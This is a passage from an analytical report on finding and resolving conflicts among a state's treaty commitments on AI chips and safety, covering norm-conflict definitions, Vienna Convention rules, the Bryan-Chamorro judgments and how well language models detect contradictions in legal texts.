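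Koskenniemi (2006), in *Fragmentation of International Law*, a report for the International Law Commission, defined conflict more broadly than Pauwelyn. He included any situation in which two rules or principles "suggest different ways of dealing with a problem", even if the treaties merely pursue opposed policies. That definition suited a study of how international law was splitting into specialised fields. But it would put most of Pax Silica in conflict with most of WAICO, and a government would learn little from it about what it has to do.

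The Vienna Convention's rules on successive treaties apply to treaties on the "same subject-matter", and a government might argue that a trade agreement and an AI safety agreement deal with different subjects. Koskenniemi argued that such labels are informal, since a treaty on shipping chemicals by sea belongs to maritime, environmental and trade law at once. Two rules have the same subject matter if they give incompatible results when applied to the same facts. The researcher should therefore compare a chip clause in an investment treaty with an inspection clause in a safety treaty, even if different ministries keep them.

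Yip (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law*, objects that both definitions compare texts and ignore context. For example, international law forbids a state to invade its neighbour, but it also requires an army that has done so to keep order in the occupied territory, by force if necessary. The wording of these rules conflicts, but lawyers seldom treat them as a conflict because one aims to prevent wars and the other to limit the harm they do. Yip would ask whether people experience the two rules as incompatible in context. This is a good reason to have a person review every conflict that a method finds. But Yip's question is a poor test to use alone, since two governments may experience the same texts differently, as Washington and Beijing do with their trade truce.

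### Rewriting every clause in the same form

Treaty drafters vary their wording, so a contradiction between a short sentence and a paragraph with three sub-clauses is hard to see. To make the terms easier to compare, analysts can rewrite each clause under seven headings: who acts, what they do, whether they must, must not or may do it, what they do it to, on what condition, with what exceptions, and between which dates.

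The words *must*, *must not* and *may* come from deontic logic, the formal study of duties and permissions. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each can be expressed through the others. For example, "A must not export" means the same as "it is not the case that A may export". A clause under which A "is not entitled to refuse" an application therefore becomes "A must accept the application".

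A clause worded as a permission can impose a duty. If A has promised C that "C's companies may buy 20,000 chips a year", the researcher should record this as "A must not block the purchases". Otherwise, if A has also promised to block them, the list would show a direct contradiction as only a clash with a permission.

With the clauses in this form, three combinations are worth flagging whenever the objects and dates overlap: one promise requires an action and the other forbids it; one requires an action and the other permits not doing it; or one forbids an action and the other permits it. Of these, only the first meets Jenks's definition. Two promises that both require actions can also clash if the actions exclude each other or use up the same supply.

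Suppose State A promises State B: "From 2027 to 2030, State A shall not approve the re-export of advanced AI chips to any buyer outside State B's approved list, unless State B consents in writing." It then promises State C: "From 2029 to 2032, State A shall supply 20,000 AI servers a year to State C's research cloud once payment has arrived, except after a natural disaster." The servers would come from B's manufacturers, so each delivery would be a re-export.

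| Heading | Promise to B | Promise to C | Do they meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | State A | State A | Yes |
| Action | Approve re-export | Supply, which needs approval | Yes |
| Force | Must not | Must | Opposed |
| Object | Advanced AI chips, for buyers not on B's list | 20,000 AI servers a year, for C's research cloud | If the servers hold such chips and the cloud is not on the list |
| Condition | None | C has paid | Once C pays |
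| Exception | B consents in writing | Natural disaster | Neither applies in a normal year unless B consents |
| Dates | 2027–2030 | 2029–2032 | 2029 and 2030 |

The terms openly contradict each other in 2029 and 2030 if the servers contain advanced chips, the cloud is not on B's list, C has paid and B refuses consent. A should write down all of these conditions, because changing any one could remove the contradiction. A could buy servers with weaker chips, persuade C to start in 2031, or ask B to approve the research cloud. If the clause had said that A *may* supply the servers, Pauwelyn would have found a conflict but Jenks would not.

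Condensing a clause can also hide a difference. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) tested language models on 101 pairs of American and European guidance on medicines, asking whether the two regulators agreed or diverged or, in some cases, whether one was silent. A model that read the full text scored 0.83 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real cases and penalises false reports. The same kind of model scored about 0.17 lower when it first reduced each text to a structured list of obligations. In one pair on gene therapy, the American text recommended 15 years and the European text left the period to be decided case by case. The model using the structured lists recorded both as recommendations and reported agreement. The sample was small and the margins of error partly overlapped, but the example is a good reason to keep the original clause beside its row in the table.

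### What a side-by-side reading misses

Whether two promises conflict can depend on how each agreement defines its terms. Suppose A promises B that it will send no "advanced chips" to C, and promises C 10,000 "advanced chips". If the agreement with B defines an advanced chip as one that scores at least 4,000 on a performance scale, and the agreement with C sets the threshold at 2,000, A can keep both promises by sending C chips that score at least 2,000 but less than 4,000. If the thresholds were swapped, every chip that satisfied the promise to C would breach the promise to B.

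Michaels and Pauwelyn (2012), in *Conflict of Norms or Conflict of Laws?*, explain why it is risky to assume that a shared word has a shared meaning. The assumption is reasonable within one country's law, because a single legislature presumably uses its terms consistently. Separate legal systems have no common legislature, and even "contract" in English law differs from *contrat* in French law. It is just as easy to assume wrongly that different words refer to different things. Agreements that refer to "accelerators", "servers" and "computing capacity" may all concern the same machines.

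**Dynamic references.** Someone has to repeat the comparison whenever B amends its export rules, and it makes sense to run it on any change that B has formally proposed. The exact wording matters too. If A has promised both B and D controls *at least as strict* as theirs, it can satisfy both by applying the stricter rule in each case, but if it has promised both of them *the same* controls as theirs, it will be in breach as soon as B and D treat a single chip differently.

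Under a **most-favoured-partner clause**, a state promises one partner treatment as good as it gives any other. Pauwelyn explains that under the WTO's general version, members who lower trade barriers among themselves must extend the benefit to all members, unless they meet the conditions for a regional arrangement such as a free-trade area. In an AI agreement, the clause might concern the speed of licensing. Suppose A promises C in 2026 to decide its licence applications as quickly as anyone else's, and promises B to consult it for 30 days before licensing any sale to C. The two promises are compatible until 2028, when A promises D a decision within ten days, in an agreement that mentions neither B nor C. C can then demand a decision within ten days too, so A can no longer complete the 30-day consultation with B in time.

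**Exceptions.** An apparent contradiction may disappear once the researcher reads the exceptions. If A's promise to supply C does not apply to "measures that State A considers necessary for its security", A can probably stop a shipment at B's request without breaching the agreement. Pauwelyn writes that international law presumes that states do not intend to contradict their earlier treaties, so an interpreter should prefer a reading that reconciles two texts if the words allow it. For this reason, he expects genuine conflicts to be rare.

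An exception does not always resolve a contradiction. One that protects A's *own* security may not cover a chip that only B considers a security risk. An exception may also require notice or expire after six months. A partner that discovers how much an exception weakens a commitment may feel misled, even if it has no legal complaint. The researcher should therefore keep the pair on the list and note that the exception resolves the contradiction and which party may invoke it.

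### Promises that clash only when taken together

So far the method compares two clauses at a time, which can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose A expects 100,000 AI chips in 2027 and has promised 50,000 of them to B, 40,000 to C and 30,000 to D. A can keep any two of these promises, since the largest two total 90,000 chips. But all three total 120,000, so A will be 20,000 short.

This is *joint infeasibility*, which means that a party can keep any two of its commitments together but not all of them. Jenks's definition refers to "two treaties", so it does not obviously cover this case. Marceau quotes an encyclopedia definition that does, because it refers to "two (or more)" instruments with obligations that a party cannot perform at the same time.

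Whether commitments can all be met can depend on facts outside the agreements. If A obtained 120,000 chips, the conflict would disappear. If its supplier could deliver only 85,000, A could not keep its promises to both B and C, even without D. The record should therefore include A's expected supply and the source of that estimate.

Promises can be jointly infeasible even when nothing is scarce. In the licensing example above, A could keep any two of its promises to B, C and D, but not all three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) shows how to build a set of claims like this from any three or more points. Each claim requires a different pair of points to have different colours, and there is one colour fewer than there are points. For example, suppose A hosts data for B, C and D, and has promised that no two of them will share an operator. That makes three promises,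 one for each pair of partners. If only two operators have security clearance, A can keep any two of the promises, but not all three.

With four partners and three cleared operators, there would be six such promises. A could keep any five of them but not all six, so someone who checked every pair and every group of three would find no contradiction.

Checking larger groups of agreements soon becomes impractical. Twelve agreements form 66 pairs and 220 triples, and a thirteenth would add another 12 pairs and 66 triples. If each of the twelve contains 20 clauses, there are 26,400 pairs of clauses from different agreements. Most of these pairs are unrelated, so the method starts with objects and dates. For example, a promise about inspections in 2027 usually doesn't need to be compared with a promise about chip deliveries in 2031.

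For scarce goods, the researcher instead keeps a ledger with a line for each resource in each year, such as chips, data-centre power or inspectors' working days, and adds up everything A has promised from it. One sum is enough to find the shortage of 20,000 chips, however many partners are involved. For promises that do not involve quantities, the best check is to try to write one plan that keeps them all, covering details such as which operator hosts whose data and who gets a licence when. If somebody can write such a plan, the promises are compatible on the facts it assumes. Otherwise, the point where the attempt fails usually shows which promises are responsible.

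### What software can find

Reading 26,400 pairs of clauses would take a lawyer months, so language models are an obvious thing to try. Computer scientists have worked on a simpler version of the task for some years. ContractNLI, a dataset that Yuta Koreeda and Christopher Manning released in 2021, paired 607 non-disclosure agreements with 17 fixed statements. A model had to decide whether each agreement supported, contradicted or did not mention each statement, but it did not have to compare one agreement with another.

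Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, came closer to the researcher's problem. They built a system for a US police department whose 84 policy documents had accumulated over many years, and tested it on 302 pairs of real sections, 26 of which conflicted. The system recognised 23 of the 26 conflicts when it received both sections, but 16 when it had to find the matching section itself. Baker and colleagues had tuned it to flag too much rather than miss a conflict, so it raises many false alarms. If a tool wrongly flagged one pair in twenty, 26,400 pairs of clauses would produce about 1,300 false alarms.

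Conflicting clauses are hard to pair because their wording can differ. Searching for passages with similar wording, a common shortcut, found only 57% of the conflicts in a separate test. For example, one police rule said that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty, while another required uniform on extra-duty jobs, and the search did not rank either among the 20 passages closest to the other. It could also miss a conflict between a ban on "re-exporting accelerators" and a promise to "equip a research cloud". Sorting clauses by object and date before giving them to a model should help, although Baker and colleagues did not test this.

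How the work is divided matters at least as much. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions between distant sections of four long documents. In one, a contract sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore but gave a Tokyo court exclusive power over termination. Ten models reviewed the documents, both as a single agent reading everything and as five agents each reading a part. Every model that could find the contradictions as a single agent lost at least two-thirds of that ability when the work was split.

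Because the original instructions had mislabelled the sections, Fukui retested one model, Claude Opus 4.7, on two of the documents with correct labels. It found 87.5% of the contradictions when it read the whole document and 15% when the sections were split. On documents without contradictions, models from most developers raised almost no false alarms when the sections were split. Successive Anthropic models missed fewer contradictions but raised more false alarms. Giving each treaty to a different agent and asking for a combined report repeats the arrangement that failed, because an agent that has read only A's agreement with B cannot know what A promised C.

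Different models and prompts also find different contradictions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested several models on finding contradictions within ten privacy policies. No real contradiction turned up in every combination of model and prompt, so running several combinations finds more contradictions but also produces more results to check. The study had no complete list of the true contradictions, so it could not measure how many all the models had missed. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), the older model GPT-4o caught 67% to 79% of inconsistent documents, depending on the method, and wrongly flagged 14% to 40% of consistent ones. The method with the fewest false alarms also missed the most inconsistent documents.

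Test results can overstate how well a detector will perform on new documents. The detector in *Time as Structure* (2026), which compares dates and periods across legal documents, found all five planted conflicts in the set used while building it, but only one of four in a blind test on new pairs. Its designers also reported trouble distinguishing provisions that contradict each other from those that lawfully apply in parallel, the same distinction on which Jenks and Pauwelyn disagree. Many of the larger test collections also contain artificial contradictions. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) used language models to insert them into existing contracts, and *LegalWiz* (2025) generated whole documents with contradictions inside and between them. Planted contradictions are usually clear-cut, and much easier to recognise than those that arise when two delegations have each tried to avoid an awkward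 subject.

None of these tests used treaties. Studies of statutes mostly deal with law that has a clear order of rank. *TypedCSIP* (2026), for example, classifies conflicts between Chinese local or administrative rules and the national laws above them. The higher law is the standard, and an expert's correction to the lower one shows where the conflict was. When a state makes promises to two equal partners, neither promise outranks the other, so neither can serve as the standard. The American and European drug guidance in *RegDivergence-101* is closer to this situation, since neither regulator outranks the other. But someone had already matched the passages, and each regulator was stating its own policy, so no single party had to comply with both.

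Newer models may well do better at judging clauses, but they still need the relevant text, and in this field much of that is missing or out of date, such as unpublished side letters, a partner's current control list and the number of chips that will arrive. None of the tests measured whether a model can detect that three promises together exceed a supply that none of them mentions. One promising approach is to have the model translate each clause into formal logic and have an ordinary program check the whole set, which gives the same answer every time. However, if the model mistranslates a clause, the program will check the wrong promise. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tried this approach on a single section of US tax law, for one type of inconsistency and with one human evaluator.

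A ministry can test a tool on its own agreements by adding about ten contradictions of the kinds described above to a copy of the inventory, including at least one that involves three promises. It then counts how many of these the tool reports and how many of the tool's other reports are false. Lawyers should still read the most important clauses themselves, starting with binding promises of specific quantities and dates, and should compare all the partners' texts side by side.

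## Deciding which treaty commitment prevails

In the example of the re-exported servers, State A cannot both withhold approval as it promised State B and deliver as it promised State C. If only one of these promises is in a treaty, the legal answer is easy. A must keep the treaty, and the partner with the non-binding instrument has only a political complaint. If both are in treaties in force, A's lawyers have to work out whether international law puts one ahead of the other. They would normally ask these questions in order:

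1. Can an interpreter reasonably read the two texts as compatible?
2. Does either treaty contain a conflict clause that settles the matter?
3. Does a superior rule apply, such as a binding decision of the UN Security Council?
4. Do the two treaties have the same parties?
5. If so, which treaty is later, and is one of the rules more specific?

When two treaties have different parties, as they do here, no general rule decides which one prevails. A must keep both commitments and is legally responsible for whichever one it breaks.

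Most of the relevant rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties. These include China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Malaysia and Kazakhstan. The United States and France are not parties, and France voted against the text in 1969.

Many rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bind even states that have not joined it, because they are also customary law. In 1971 the ICJ treated the rules on breach as largely customary, and in 1999 it applied the rules on interpretation to a boundary dispute between Botswana and Namibia, neither of which had joined the Convention. Courts have had fewer occasions to decide whether Article 30, on successive treaties, is customary law. Article 30's status hardly matters when a state has made commitments to two different partners, because the result follows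 from two settled principles. States must perform their treaties in good faith, and under Article 34 a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent.

The other main guide is the International Law Commission's work on fragmentation, finished in 2006. It includes a long study and 42 short conclusions about how rules of international law relate to one another. The study group, chaired by Koskenniemi, agreed on the conclusions, and the Commission "took note" of them, to be read together with the study, according to the United Nations. They are therefore persuasive but not binding. *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, suggested that the WTO's Appellate Body might use the work in its decisions. The Appellate Body cited it in 2011, in a dispute over subsidies to Airbus.

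### Reading the treaties together

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to also consider other relevant international law that applies between the parties, which can include other treaties. Under Conclusion 4 of the 2006 work, the rules should be read, as far as possible, as "a single set of compatible obligations".

Suppose A has promised B "prompt" decisions on chip licences, and a later treaty between them requires a safety test that takes 60 days. An interpreter can read "prompt" as "promptly after the test". If A had promised a decision "within 30 days of the application", an interpreter could not honestly reconcile the two commitments.

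The ICJ used Article 31(3)(c) in the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, which concerned US attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States relied on a 1955 treaty with Iran that permitted measures necessary to protect a party's "essential security interests". The Court read that exception alongside the general law on the use of force and decided that it did not cover the attacks, though Iran lost its claim for other reasons. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had replaced the clause it was meant to interpret with general international law. That is a real risk of the method, but the case still matters for AI agreements because many of them have security exceptions. A partner challenging a ban on chip exports could cite other rules that bind both states to argue for a narrower reading of the exception.

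It is less clear which other treaties count. In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, a WTO panel decided that it had to consider another treaty only if every WTO member was party to it. No AI treaty is likely to pass that test soon. The test also has the odd effect of isolating a treaty further from the rest of the law as more states join it. Koskenniemi's group set no such condition. Its conclusion 21 treats another treaty as particularly relevant where parties to the treaty being interpreted have also joined the other one, or where it shows their shared understanding of a term.

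None of this helps A much against B. A's treaty with C does not apply in relations between A and B, so B can insist on the ordinary meaning of its own treaty with A. Under the conclusions, states with duties under different treaties should accommodate those duties to one another, but without undermining their partners' substantive rights.

Interpretation can also create a conflict after signature, because the meaning of a general term may change. In 2009 the ICJ considered an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica free navigation on the San Juan river, in Nicaragua, for purposes of *comercio*. It held that the word now covers carrying tourists, since the term was general and the treaty had no end date. Conclusion 23 supports the same approach to concepts that depend on later technical developments. If A promises C "advanced AI chips" until 2035, C could argue that this means chips that are advanced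 in the year of delivery. A might then owe C chips that did not exist when it signed and that B has since restricted. A definition with a fixed performance threshold would make that argument much harder.

### Conflict clauses and superior rules

A conflict clause settles which treaty prevails between states that have accepted it. If the treaty between A and C states that it is subject to A's treaty with B, C has agreed to give way, and A can refuse the servers without breaching either treaty. But such clauses may not affect the rights of third parties (Conclusion 30). If the treaty with C instead states that it prevails over all of A's other agreements, B keeps its rights against A, because B never agreed to that clause.

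Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under any other international agreement, and no clause can override this. Conclusion 35 applies the same rule to binding decisions of UN organs such as the Security Council. In December 2017, for example, the Council banned states from supplying North Korea with industrial machinery in customs chapters 84 and 85, which include servers and chips. If A had promised servers to a North Korean institute, it would have to obey the ban, and its promise would not apply to the extent that it conflicted.

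The ICJ applied Article 103 of the UN Charter in 1992, in a case about the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 convention on aviation security allowed it to try the two suspects itself, but the Security Council had ordered Libya to surrender them. The Court refused Libya's request for interim protection, finding at that early stage that Libya's duty to obey the Council prevailed over the convention.

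Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties, is unlikely to settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing about chips, because each can veto any Security Council decision that would bind it. A national export rule has no comparable priority, however important the country that made it, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

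Peremptory norms rank above any treaty but matter even less often here. They are the few rules that states may never depart from, such as the prohibitions of aggression, slavery, genocide and torture. A treaty that conflicts with one is entirely void, while a treaty that conflicts with the Charter is inapplicable only to the extent of the conflict. For example, a treaty to supply chips for a system that both governments meant to use for genocide would be void. Ordinary disputes about licences and model tests do not involve peremptory norms.

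### Article 30 and the more specific rule

If the lawyers still have a conflict after these questions, they turn to Article 30. Its five paragraphs work as follows:

1. The article applies to successive treaties "relating to the same subject matter", and remains subject to Article 103 of the Charter.
2. If a treaty states that it is subject to another treaty, or that nobody should consider it incompatible with another treaty, the other treaty prevails. It does not matter which is earlier.
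3. If all parties to the earlier treaty have also joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later.
4. If only some of them have joined, the answer depends on the pair of states. Between two states that have joined both treaties, the later one prevails, as in paragraph 3. Between a state that has joined both and a state that has joined only one, the treaty they share governs.
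5. Paragraph 4 leaves open whether a side agreement is permissible under Article 41, whether a partner may end or suspend a treaty for breach under Article 60, and whether a state is responsible for making or performing a treaty that is incompatible with its duties to someone else.

Paragraph 3 contains the *later-in-time rule*, under which a later treaty prevails over an earlier one on the same subject between the same parties. The rule is based on consent, since states that made an agreement together can change it together, and their newest text is usually the best evidence of what they now want. Paragraph 4 applies the same idea only to the states that consented to the later treaty.

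It can be hard to decide which treaty is later. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, its chief drafter, Humphrey Waldock, explained that the relevant date was the treaty's adoption, not its entry into force. On that view, the Council of Europe's AI convention, adopted in May 2024, is earlier than a trade treaty concluded in 2025, even if the convention takes effect years later. However, Article 30 applies only once both treaties bind the states concerned.

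Article 30 does not mention the *special-over-general rule*, the principle that an interpreter should prefer the more specific of two applicable rules, but courts use it anyway. Koskenniemi's group gave three reasons for preferring the specific rule: it usually takes better account of its context, often gives a fairer result, and often reflects what the states intended. In a 1924 case about a Greek businessman's concessions in Palestine, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, compared the British mandate over the territory with a protocol to the 1923 peace settlement with Turkey. It held that in case of doubt the protocol should prevail because it was special and more recent.

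The date and the degree of detail both favoured the protocol. When they favour different commitments, there is no fixed answer. Under conclusion 6, the choice depends on context, and conclusion 10 lists reasons for keeping the general rule, such as avoiding harm to third parties who benefit from it. Even when the special rule prevails, the general rule normally still applies to everything the special rule does not cover.

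### The same two states sign twice

Suppose that in 2026 A promises B to decide every application to export chips to B within 30 days. In 2028 they sign a safety treaty under which A may not license chips for a large data centre until a joint team has inspected it, which takes 60 days.

Both states have joined both treaties, so the later-in-time rule applies. A must wait for the inspection before licensing chips for a large data centre, and B cannot complain about the delay because it agreed to the new procedure. The 30-day limit still applies to chips for small laboratories, which the 2028 treaty does not cover.

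Article 59 ends the whole earlier treaty, but only if the parties meant the later one to govern the matter, or if the two are so incompatible that the parties cannot apply them at the same time. If the parties intended only to suspend the earlier treaty, it is suspended instead. Here the later treaty overrides a single deadline for one kind of buyer, so Article 59 does not apply. A government that wants to end the earlier treaty should say so in the later one, because otherwise the parties may argue for years about which parts still apply.

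The two rules conflict if the dates are reversed. In 2026, A and B agree on inspections for large data centres. In 2028, they sign a broad trade treaty that promises licences for "all goods" within 30 days. The later-in-time rule favours the deadline, but the special-over-general rule favours the inspections.

The context would probably favour the inspections. A short clause on all goods is weak evidence that two governments meant to abandon a safety procedure they had negotiated in detail. Conclusion 26 supports this, since it treats the later-in-time rule as strongest within one *regime*, a group of linked treaties with similar aims. It does not automatically give priority to the later treaty when one is about trade and the other about safety. But B could reply that "all goods" allows no exceptions. If the negotiating record shows that the two delegations discussed inspections and decided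 to drop them, B should win.

### Two partners, two incompatible promises

A's promises to B about re-export and to C about servers are in separate treaties, each with only two parties. Under the fourth paragraph of Article 30, each pair of states has to look at the treaty they share:

| States | Treaty between them | If A delivers the servers | If A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Re-export treaty | A breaches its promise to B | No breach |
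| A and C | Supply treaty | No breach | A breaches its promise to C |
| B and C | None | B has no claim against C | C has no claim against B |

Signing first does not give B priority. The rules that favor the later or more specific treaty do not help C either, because they apply only between states that are party to both treaties. In conclusion 25, Koskenniemi's group wrote that in this situation, the question of which treaty a state should perform, and which breach should make it responsible, "cannot be answered by a general rule".

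A may choose which commitment to keep, but it is liable for breaking the other. Under the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as a statement of customary law, a state that breaks an international duty must stop the breach and make full reparation. Full reparation means restoring the earlier situation where possible and paying compensation for the remaining loss. If A refuses to deliver the servers and C has to rent replacements at an extra cost of $40 million, C can claim roughly that sum. If A delivers them, B will struggle to put a monetary value on the damage to its security.

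A might therefore prefer to break its commitment to B if it considered only the size of the likely award. But B may have more leverage in practice, because it controls the supply of chips and can respond by refusing A the next shipment.

Article 60 also lets the disappointed partner end a two-party treaty, or suspend all or part of it, if the other party commits a *material breach*. This means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Approving one unlisted shipment by mistake would probably not qualify, but approving 20,000 servers a year as a matter of policy almost certainly would. The partner normally has to give notice and wait three months. A cannot use its own breach as grounds to end the treaty. C gets no chips by ending its treaty, so it may well prefer to keep the treaty in force and claim compensation.

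Under Article 34, A's treaty with B creates no duties for C, so B cannot demand that C return the servers. C is probably not responsible for accepting them either, even if it knew of A's promise to B. Under the 2001 articles, a state that assists another state's breach is responsible only if the same act would also be a breach if the assisting state did it, and C never promised B anything.

In 1953 Hersch Lauterpacht, then in charge of the Commission's work on treaties, proposed that a treaty should be void if performing it would breach an earlier one. Under that rule, B would have won, and C might have received damages if it had not known of the earlier treaty. The Commission dropped the idea. Lauterpacht's rule would have discouraged double-dealing, but it would also have made C's treaty depend on promises that C might have no way to discover. That would be a serious drawback for AI governance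 today, because so many agreements are unpublished.

Under Conclusion 25, the one good solution is for the states concerned to agree on a different arrangement. B could consent to the shipments, or C could accept less powerful servers.

### Two of three parties make a side agreement

Suppose instead that A, B and C join a treaty that requires each to let joint inspectors examine any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Two years later, A and B agree not to ask for inspections of each other.

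Article 41 governs such side agreements between some of the parties to a treaty. A and B may make one if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty does not mention such agreements, theirs must not affect the other parties' rights or the performance of their duties, and it must not depart from a provision essential to carrying out the purpose of the treaty as a whole. A and B must also tell C what they intend to do.

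This agreement fails on both conditions. C accepted inspections because A and B did, and it loses the assurance that inspectors would have given it about A's and B's training runs. The exemption also removes the procedure that the treaty exists to provide. By contrast, A and B could agree to inspect each other at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because C would lose nothing and take on no extra duties. Koskenniemi's group noted that states often use side agreements to let a willing few go further than the rest.

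Two states can usually change trade promises between themselves more easily than security promises. Many trade promises are separate exchanges between pairs of states, such as one tariff cut for another. In an arms control treaty, each state's restraint typically depends on everyone else's, so exempting two members can make the whole arrangement pointless. A treaty on AI inspections would be closer to arms control in this respect.

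The Vienna Convention does not make an impermissible side agreement void. A and B would still owe C the inspections and would be responsible for refusing them. If the breach is material, C could respond under Article 60, but its remedies are more limited than under a two-party treaty. C may suspend the treaty between itself and a defaulting state if the breach specially affects C. It may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, which C could fairly argue here. Ending the treaty requires the unanimous agreement of the parties not at fault.

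Treaties can also replace Article 41 with rules of their own. In 2015 Peru defended an import duty before the WTO's Appellate Body by citing a free-trade agreement with Guatemala that allowed it. The Appellate Body replied that WTO law's own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements prevail over Article 41. Two WTO members therefore cannot assume that a bilateral chip agreement changes their WTO duties, even towards each other.

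### The Bryan-Chamorro judgments

The best-known judgments on incompatible promises to two partners are more than a century old. They came from a court that El Salvador, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Honduras created in 1907 to settle their disputes. It was the world's first international court of justice, according to *The Central American Court of Justice (1907-1918)*.

In August 1914 Nicaragua and the United States signed the Bryan-Chamorro Treaty. For $3 million, Nicaragua gave the United States the exclusive right to build a canal across its territory, by the San Juan river or any other route, and the right to a naval base on the Gulf of Fonseca, which Nicaragua shares with Honduras and El Salvador. Costa Rica and El Salvador each sued Nicaragua. The two judgments came on 30 September 1916 and 9 March 1917, according to WorldCourts, a database of international case law.

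Costa Rica relied on the 1858 treaty about the San Juan River, which required Nicaragua to consult Costa Rica before making any canal contract. In 1888, US President Grover Cleveland, arbitrating between the two countries, had defined which of Costa Rica's rights a canal might injure. Nicaragua needed Costa Rica's agreement if a project would injure those rights, and otherwise only had to ask its opinion.

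The court held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's rights under the 1858 treaty, the Cleveland award and the Central American peace treaty of 1907. In El Salvador's case, it found that the naval base threatened El Salvador's security and violated its rights in the Gulf, which El Salvador held jointly with its neighbours. It ordered Nicaragua to use all possible legal means to restore the position that existed before the Bryan-Chamorro Treaty. The court did not declare that treaty void in either case, because the United States was not a party to the proceedings and had never accepted the court's authority.

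Nicaragua refused to accept either judgment and explained why in a circular note of November 1917, reproduced in the US State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1917). It first argued that its treaties were compatible, because the United States had bought an option, was not yet building anything, and might never choose the San Juan route. Nicaragua therefore saw no canal contract to consult Costa Rica about, and pointed out that nobody had flooded Costa Rican land or blocked the river.

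The court's view is more convincing, even though the option might never have been used. A duty to consult before making a contract is of little use if a state can first sell the right to build and then wait to see whether the buyer uses it. Similarly, a state that had promised to consult B before committing chips to anyone else would breach that promise by signing a supply treaty with C without doing so, even if it had not yet shipped any chips. Article 30(5) now recognises that responsibility may arise from either the "conclusion or application" of an incompatible treaty.

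Nicaragua also argued that the court could not rule on the treaty without affecting a third state outside the court's jurisdiction. It said it could not restore the old position without breaking its treaty with the United States. Nicaragua had indeed made incompatible promises, but this was a poor defence because it had created the conflict itself by signing that treaty, and neither of its neighbours had agreed to give up anything.

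The note's argument about Honduras was stronger. In September 1916 the Honduran government had protested that it did not share the Gulf's waters with El Salvador, and that a court could hardly decide the point in a case to which Honduras was not a party. In a later dispute, a chamber of the International Court of Justice (1992) examined the 1917 judgment and reached much the same result on the shared waters. But it treated the judgment as a precedent to consider and did not hold Honduras bound by it.

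Neither winner gained much from its victory. The treaty stayed in place, and the United States kept its rights under it. The five governments let the court's ten-year founding convention lapse in 1918. The United States never built the canal, and it ended the treaty by agreement with Nicaragua in 1970. Costa Rica did use its judgment later, annexing the text to its *Memorial of Costa Rica* (2006) in the ICJ case about navigation on the San Juan, in which the Court decided that *comercio* included tourism.

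Modern courts have decided few cases of this kind, as Koskenniemi's group acknowledged. The group cites *Slivenko v. Latvia*, in which Latvia had expelled a Russian officer's family and relied on a 1994 treaty with Russia about the withdrawal of Russian troops. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights held that Latvia could not use that treaty to limit its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, which it had ratified later. In 2003 the court found that the expulsion had violated the rights of the officer's wife and daughter.

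The human rights court probably put its own convention first because its job is to apply that convention. An arbitral tribunal under the supply treaty between A and C would likewise look mainly at what A owed C. A tribunal under the treaty with B could then hold A responsible for obeying the first tribunal's award. A should therefore compare the dispute clauses of both treaties before deciding which promise to break.

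### Objections to the rules

The phrase "same subject matter" in Article 30 has been criticized since the 1960s. Ian Sinclair, a British government lawyer who took part in the Vienna conference, argued in *The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1984) that it should be read strictly, to exclude a general treaty that only indirectly touches a provision of an earlier one. On his reading, Article 30 might not apply between a trade treaty and an AI safety treaty. Koskenniemi's test of incompatible results would bring both treaties within the article.

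The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. If Article 30 does not apply and the parties are the same, a court still has to decide which rule they intended to prevail, and will consider the treaties' dates and how detailed each one is. If the parties differ, both readings give the same result, because A owes its duties to B and C under separate treaties. The phrase matters most when two states sign a broad treaty after a narrow one, and even then Koskenniemi's group would not apply the later-in-time rule automatically.

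A more fundamental objection is that the Convention doesn't resolve the conflicts that most need a rule. In *Resolving Treaty Conflicts* (2005), the American law professor Christopher Borgen argued that its rules work tolerably well when the same states sign both treaties, but leave the choice to politicians when the partners differ. States with incompatible treaties will then tend to favour the more powerful partner or the one they need more. On this account, a state that promised servers to a small country and export restrictions to its chip supplier would probably keep its promise to the supplier.

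This is largely right as a prediction, but a fixed order of priority would not necessarily be better. If the earlier treaty always prevailed, two states could reserve a whole supply of chips in an unpublished agreement and defeat every later buyer's claim. If the later one did, A could escape any promise by making a new one to somebody else. The existing rule at least leaves each partner with a claim that the others cannot sign away. The small country may not get its servers, but it can demand compensation and use that claim in negotiations, which conclusion 28 recommends as the normal way to settle such disputes. The claim is worth much less if A never agreed to a court or tribunal that could enforce it.

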